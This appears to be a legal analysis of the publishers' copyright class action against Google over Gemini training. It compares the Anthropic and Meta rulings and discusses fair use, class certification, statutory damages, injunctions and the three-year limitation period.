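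The publishers may have a better chance arguing that they lost licence fees. Judge Bibas accepted harm to a potential market for training data, while Judges Alsup and Chhabria rejected similar arguments. IPWatchdog reports that Judge Alsup thought the market too speculative, but he accepted that such a market could develop and said the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to it. Wiley's licensing revenue can prove that a market exists, but not that publishers have a legal right to control it.

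The Second Circuit's decisions could support either result. In *Texaco*, the court counted lost licence fees because Texaco's photocopies served the same purpose as the journal. In later cases, it refused to count fees for transformative uses. The publishers therefore can't rely on lost licence fees without addressing the purpose of Google's copying. Judge Preska may disregard most of those fees if she finds the training highly transformative, but they could decide the case if she finds it only slightly transformative.

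The copying itself causes a smaller and clearer loss. Judge Alsup held that each pirated book Anthropic downloaded took the place of one it could have bought. The publishers can apply that reasoning to a novel that Google found in a web scrape, at least if Google copied a substantial part of it. The reasoning is harder to apply to an ebook from Google Play Books, because Google already had the file and didn't need to buy another.

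### Are Google's files more like bought books or pirated ones?

The publishers will want Judge Preska to treat the files from Google's own services as stolen goods, and Google will compare them with the printed books that Anthropic bought, but neither comparison fits very well.

Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scans because the number of copies stayed the same. Anthropic owned its printed books and destroyed each one when it scanned it. Google does not own the ebooks in its shop, and if it copied one for AI, it kept the original and then had two copies, so Alsup's reason doesn't apply.

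On the other hand, the publisher sent Google the ebook, and nobody disputes that Google could store and copy it for some purposes. Judge Alsup objected to Anthropic's downloads of pirated books because Anthropic had no right to have those books at all. Google's alleged wrong was later using the file for something the publisher had not agreed to.

*Texaco* is a better comparison. Texaco also had lawful access to the articles and made extra copies for its own use. But a Texaco scientist copied the articles to read them, which is what the publisher sold them for, while Google copied books so that a computer could process them. If a judge thinks that difference is large, *Texaco* is a much weaker precedent.

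The terms on which Google received the files could still matter as evidence of bad faith. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit said that people at Ross had tried to get into Westlaw by using someone else's login details and hiding whom they worked for. The court said this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters. Google's staff did nothing like that, but they wrote that using publishers' books for AI was "highly problematic".

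Bad faith rarely decides a fair use case by itself. In 2004 the Second Circuit refused to stop critics of the self-improvement company NXIVM from quoting its course manual, even though they had got it from someone who had promised to keep it secret. The Supreme Court later doubted whether bad faith has any place in fair use. If it has none, a broken promise about ebooks would belong in a contract claim, which the publishers have not brought.

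The library scans are Google's safest source. Google never bought those books either, but the Second Circuit approved the scanning knowing that Google would keep complete copies. Google would have to justify reusing those copies for Gemini, but not acquiring them.

The books from pirate sites in the web scrapes more closely resemble Anthropic's pirated library, but the comparison is still imperfect because the publishers cannot show that Google went to those sites for the books. Judge Alsup's doubts were about a company that could have bought the books it pirated. Google could say that it was collecting web pages and did not know which books they contained, but that excuse would be much weaker if its staff knew about the pirate sites and left them in the data.

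### If the training was lawful

Anthropic's experience shows how the publishers' other counts could survive a ruling that Google's training was fair use. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) similarly argues that the 2025 decisions do not broadly protect companies that acquire or keep data unlawfully.

Much depends on whether the judge follows Judge Alsup in treating those copies as a separate use. *Warhol* gives that approach some support, because the Supreme Court looked at one specific use of Warhol's picture. But the Court did not say how to divide a process in which one copy leads to the next. Sag argues in the OpenAI cases that taking material from disreputable sources is not a distinct use, and that a court should consider the source only when it assesses market harm. Under Judge Chhabria's approach, the claims would also largely succeed or fail together.

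Even then, the publishers could keep a claim over works that Google copied but never used for training, because Google cannot defend those copies by their use in training. It could argue that it had to collect more books than it needed so that it could choose among them. That would be a reasonable explanation for copies it examined and deleted, but a poor one for books it kept for years.

The claim over web scrapes is less likely to survive on its own. Google appears to have downloaded C4 to train models, and it did train them. It can also argue that it could not have searched billions of pages for the publishers' books before copying the pages. The publishers would need to show that Google knew about the pirated books, or that it kept the text for a purpose other than training.

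If a court ruled that training was not fair use, Google would have great difficulty defending its stockpile of books, since its best reason for copying them was to train Gemini.

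## Who could be in the class and what Google could owe

If Google loses on fair use, what it owes will depend mainly on how many books and articles the court counts. The plaintiffs could win at most $2.55 million in statutory damages for infringement of their seventeen sample works. Statutory damages are awards within a range set by law, which a copyright owner can choose instead of proving an actual loss. The named plaintiffs could add the rest of their own catalogues, but only a class action could add works owned by others. Google therefore has almost as much reason to oppose class certification as to argue fair use.

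### The proposed class

Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs want to represent the "legal or beneficial owners" of registered books and journal articles that Google copied without permission. The class would cover copying from Google's own services, from web scrapes and during training.

A legal owner holds the copyright or an exclusive licence, as a publisher usually does. A beneficial owner has given up the legal right in return for royalties, as many authors have, so they still lose money when someone infringes. A writer who took a flat fee instead of royalties is normally neither kind of owner.

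A book must have an ISBN, the number publishers have used to identify editions since 1970. An article needs either a DOI, a permanent identifier for the article, or an ISSN, which identifies the journal. These rules would leave out self-published ebooks that have only Amazon's product number. In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California included such books in the class he certified against Anthropic.

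The owner must also have registered the work either within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Google copied it. The publishers took these deadlines from the Copyright Act. Courts presume that a registration made within five years is valid, and an owner who misses both of the other deadlines generally can't claim statutory damages.

The wording of the class definition could exclude more books than the publishers intend. Suppose Google scanned a book for its search engine in 2007, the publisher registered it in 2009, and Google copied the scan for AI in 2021. Google would have "reproduced" the book before it was registered, so the book could be excluded, even though the Second Circuit later ruled that such scanning was lawful. The publishers have reserved the right to revise the definition and may need to do so.

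The definition may also include too many people, because it covers anyone who owns a copyright "in whole or in part". A film company that owns only the screen rights to a novel could arguably qualify. Judge Alsup avoided this problem by limiting the class to owners of the right to make copies.

### A novel, an article and a textbook

Suppose a publisher releases a novel in March 2020 and registers it in May. The novel qualifies even if Google copied it on the day it came out, because the publisher registered it within three months. If the novelist earns royalties, both the novelist and the publisher belong to the class. They would still need evidence that Google copied the book.

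An unregistered journal article does not qualify. Registering an older article now would not bring it into the class if Google has already copied it. The copyright owner could still register it and sue Google individually for actual losses and any profits Google made from the article, but would probably recover less than the legal fees. Registration tends to be less routine for journal articles than for trade books, so this rule could exclude much of academic publishing, Elsevier's field, from the class.

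Suppose a professor writes a biology textbook and transfers the copyright to an educational publisher for a 10 per cent royalty. The publisher is the legal owner and the professor is the beneficial owner. If the publisher registered the book in time, both belong to the class, but they must share one award. A colleague who wrote the exercises for a flat fee would get nothing.

New editions make it harder to count works. Each has its own ISBN and often its own registration, but the registration for a book's ninth edition normally covers only the material that was new in that edition. If Google copied all nine editions, the two sides would probably disagree about whether to count them as nine works or one.

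### What a judge has to find

Copyright class actions have become more common since AI companies began training on books. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) described a "sudden spike" in intellectual property suits filed as proposed class actions.

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must find that the class is too large for everyone to join the suit individually and that its members share an important question. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. The last requirement may cause trouble because authors and publishers would have to share the money. Judge Alsup expected few disputes between them, since they "are in business together". Textbook authors now want their own lawyers in the California case, which suggests that he was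 too optimistic.

A class seeking money must meet two more requirements. The questions its members share must outweigh those that differ between members, and a class action must be better than separate lawsuits. The publishers also want the court to certify the class for an injunction. For that, they would have to show that Google treated the whole class in much the same way, but not that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones.

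Google argues that copyright owners can sue for themselves. That argument holds for Hachette, which can afford to sue, but it is much weaker for a poet with one registered book, even though the court could order Google to pay the poet's legal fees if the poet won.

### Google's objection in California

In the California case, Google argues that a court would have to examine ownership, licensing and damages one work at a time. At the February hearing, Google's lawyer David Kramer went through some of the named plaintiffs' works. According to Courthouse News Service, he said that Hope Larson did not own the cover image of her graphic novel *Chiggers*, and that she had admitted making another title as work for hire, so she did not own its copyright.

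Hachette and Cengage also had to file two more declarations about ownership after Google questioned the sample works they had chosen. Google can reasonably ask how much proof of ownership a million books would require when ten hand-picked ones needed extra declarations.

The authors' lawyers reply in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* that Google put every work through the same systems. They say registration records and ISBNs can identify the books, and that fair use and wilfulness depend on what Google did. They also argue that differences in damages alone cannot prevent class certification.

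Ownership may be less of a problem than Google says. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers successfully claimed about 91 per cent of the eligible books. But Anthropic had already agreed to pay, so it had no reason to challenge individual claims, as Google could at a trial.

Google's best objection to the class is licensing. It has contracts with many of the publishers in the proposed class, whereas Anthropic had none with the publishers whose books it took. A judge could deal with each agreement once if the publishers signed a few standard ones, but if they negotiated their own terms, the claim over ebooks they supplied could split into hundreds of smaller disputes.

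The authors in California have tried to avoid some of this by excluding works whose owners expressly licensed Google to use them for AI. The New York definition covers works copied "without such owner's authorization", so the judge might have to interpret a licence to decide whether a publisher belongs to the class.

In April 2025 Judge Lee struck out the authors' circular "fail-safe" class, whose members a court couldn't identify until it decided who should win. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* (2025) quotes her suggested replacement, which would cover every US owner of a copyrighted work that Google used to train its models. The New York definition is less circular than the one she rejected, because a lack of permission does not settle fair use.

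### Finding the books

Kramer said that Google kept no lists of individual works used in training, then asked Judge Lee, "How do we know what works are covered?" The authors' lawyer Lesley Weaver said Kramer's claim made no sense, because Google keeps track of its training data to improve its models.

Judge Alsup faced a similar problem in the case against Anthropic. He certified a class for books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, because Anthropic had also downloaded catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs. He refused to include a third collection, Books3, whose 196,640 files were identified only by filenames, some as vague as "math".

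Google should have good records of the ebooks in Google Play Books. Books in a web scrape are at least as hard to identify as those in Books3, because a scrape may contain half a novel without a title or an author's name.

Software can still find such text if someone supplies a copy of the book. The authors' expert in the Anthropic case proposed splitting a book into sentences and dropping any shorter than ten words. The software would convert each remaining sentence into a short code, called a hash, and look for the same codes in Anthropic's files. The publishers could search C4 this way, but they would need a digital copy of every book they wanted to find.

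A class based on library scans might be the easiest to certify. Google should have catalogue records for the scans, and the copyright owners never licensed the scanning, so the judge would have fewer contracts to interpret. But Google also has its strongest fair use defence for these copies.

### Judge Lee's pending decision

The authors proposed two new classes and three subclasses in October 2025, when they asked Judge Lee for class certification. Google called this "class-litigation-by-ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Shortly before the February hearing, Judge Lee asked the authors for a precise class definition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee instructs Plaintiffs in AI copyright suit v. Google* (2026). At the hearing, she criticised their lawyers for not discussing the changes with Google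 first.

She had not ruled on certification when the parties filed their arguments about the textbook authors on 19 October 2026, according to PayAuthors. Her ruling will not bind Judge Preska, who has not addressed certification in the New York case.

### Whether to decide fair use first

In 2012, Judge Chin certified a class of authors in the lawsuit over Google's scanning of library books. He reasoned that every author's claim came from Google's "uniform, widespread practice" of copying whole books. Google appealed, arguing that many authors benefited from Google Books and did not want to sue.

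The Second Circuit vacated the certification in July 2013 without deciding whether the class was proper. The court thought Google's argument might have some merit, but told Judge Chin to consider fair use first because the result could make the class unnecessary. He ruled for Google on fair use that November, so no class was needed.

Judge Alsup also decided fair use before class certification in *Bartz*, but Anthropic lost on its pirated library copies. He certified a class for those copies 24 days later. Anthropic had argued that some writers use AI and would not want to sue, and Google had made a similar argument about its search engine. Alsup answered that those writers could leave the class and let Anthropic use their books for free.

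Judge Preska could also rule on fair use before deciding whether to certify a class. If Google won, the ruling would bind only the five named plaintiffs, though it would discourage others from suing. If Google lost, the publishers could seek certification with a favourable ruling on the main issue, which would put Google under great pressure to settle, as Anthropic did.

### What the law allows per work

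Section 504 of the Copyright Act allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which usually means the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk.

| Award per work | 100,000 works | One million works |
|---|---:|---:|
| $750, the usual minimum | $75 million | $750 million |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $3 billion | $30 billion |
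| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $15 billion | $150 billion |

Google could therefore owe the tens to hundreds of billions of dollars in "fines" described in its internal warning, but only if nearly everything goes wrong for it. At $150,000 each, about 67,000 works would cost Google $10 billion, and about 667,000 would cost it $100 billion. At $750 each, it would take more than 13 million works to reach $10 billion.

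A jury could choose any amount within the range that applies. Judge Marrero awarded the maximum against the pirate library WeLib, but WeLib never defended itself. If the publishers cite the internal warnings as proof of wilfulness, Google can answer that it reasonably believed its copying was fair use, citing the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta as support. A court can reduce an award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, but the internal warnings would make that very hard to argue.

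Anthropic argued that $150,000 for each of five million books would be ruinous. Judge Alsup replied that Ninth Circuit precedent did not allow him to refuse class certification for that reason. The Second Circuit has suggested that a court could reduce an excessive total after certifying a class, so the largest figures in the table might be reduced on appeal even if a jury awarded them.

On the claim over copyright notices, Google could owe $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, rather than for each work. That comes to between $250 million and $2.5 billion for 100,000 violations, and ten times as much for a million. The publishers say each removal, and each later use of the altered text, should count separately, which would make the total much larger if Google cleaned the same book again for every new model. But the claim over copyright notices is also the one the publishers will have the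 most trouble proving.

### Why works matter more than copies

Copyright law allows one award of statutory damages per work for all the infringements in a case. If Google copied the same novel from Google Play Books, a library scan and a pirate website, then copied it again for ten versions of Gemini, the novel's owner would still get only one award. A jury could choose a higher amount because of the number of copies, but it could not go above the maximum.

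Winning all three copying claims over the same novel would bring at most one award. The separate claims can increase the total only if they cover different works, such as books that Google collected but never used for training.

In the Anthropic case, about seven million pirated copies yielded a list of 482,460 eligible works, or roughly 7 per cent. The files included many duplicates, and many books did not meet the registration or ISBN rules. At the same rate, Google would need to have made more than 14 million copies for a million works to be eligible. The rate might be higher for ebooks that American publishers supplied, since those publishers are more likely to have registered their books on time.

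The parties can also disagree about what counts as one work. Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) describes an author who objected that the settlement counted each registration as one work, even when the registration covered several books. In 2010 the Second Circuit allowed only one award for a music album of several songs. Google could likewise argue that a journal issue containing 20 articles warrants only one award. Elsevier would have a good counterargument if it also sold those articles separately.

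### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each eligible work before legal fees and costs. Authors and publishers filed claims for 440,490 of the works, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The default for trade and university press books was an equal split between author and publisher. Educational books had no default split, so claimants had to say what share they thought their contracts gave them.

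In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's copying and training up to 25 August 2025. Class members can still sue over Claude's output or later training. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The deal does not release any claims against Google, so an author could collect from both companies for the same book.

*Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Payments could begin in August if nobody appealed, or much later if someone did, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic is paying into the fund in four instalments, and the last $450 million is due in September 2027.

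At about $3,000 a work, Google would owe $300 million for 100,000 works or $3 billion for a million. Its parent, Alphabet, took in about $3 billion in revenue every three days in 2025, and a $150 billion judgment would equal more than four months of that revenue.

The publishers have less bargaining power than the authors had against Anthropic. Judge Alsup had already certified a class and ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, while Google hasn't lost on either point. Even with those rulings, the authors' lawyer Justin Nelson defended $3,000 a work partly because his clients could have received nothing after a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Google might still pay more per work than Anthropic if a court also ruled its training unlawful, since Anthropic had won on training.

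### Orders to stop, disclose and destroy

The publishers also want an injunction against further infringement. Even if they win, the court would first consider whether money would be enough, how much harm the order would cause each side, and whether it would serve the public interest. Google could point to the existing licensing market as evidence that money is enough, though the publishers could argue that an owner should be free to refuse a licence.

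An injunction against future copying would be easier for Google to obey than an order to take Gemini offline. Google could leave the class's books out of its next training run, but it couldn't easily remove them from a model it had already trained.

The publishers also want Google to name the books it trained on, explain how it collected and processed them, and identify any outside companies it hired to obtain them. They may learn much of this during discovery, but confidentiality rules could stop them from sharing it. A court order to publish the list would help other authors find out whether Google used their books. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly provide for such a list, so the publishers would have to persuade the judge that it was necessary to enforce their rights.

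Section 503 lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies. Google could delete training files without closing its ebook shop or search engine, since the publishers do not object to the files it keeps for those purposes. Whether it would also have to delete a Gemini model depends on whether the model contains infringing copies. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models.

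### The three-year limit

In the Second Circuit, a copyright owner has three years to sue from the time they discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for infringement that happened more than three years before the suit. The Court assumed, without deciding, that this discovery rule is valid.

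If courts instead counted from the date of each copy, the publishers could sue only over copies Google made after about 10 July 2023. That would exclude the April 2019 web scrape and the training of LaMDA, but not Gemini models that Google trained later. Under the one-award rule, a publisher that could no longer sue over a 2019 copy could still recover the full statutory award if Google copied the same book again in 2024.

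The California case may also have paused the deadline under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), but only for the claims it covered. In July, Google told Judge Lee that the authors had filed the California case "on behalf of copyright holders everywhere, including book publishers". The publishers can quote that statement if Google later argues that the case did not cover them.

But this pause can help Hachette only to sue for itself, not to represent a class. In *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people can't rely on an earlier class action to start a new one after the deadline. This may explain the timing of the New York suit. If the three years began with the California suit, the publishers needed to file their own class action before those three years ended.

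The pause may help Elsevier less. The authors' October 2025 motion proposed classes for books and images but not journal articles, so Google could argue that the time limit for suing over articles was running again by then.
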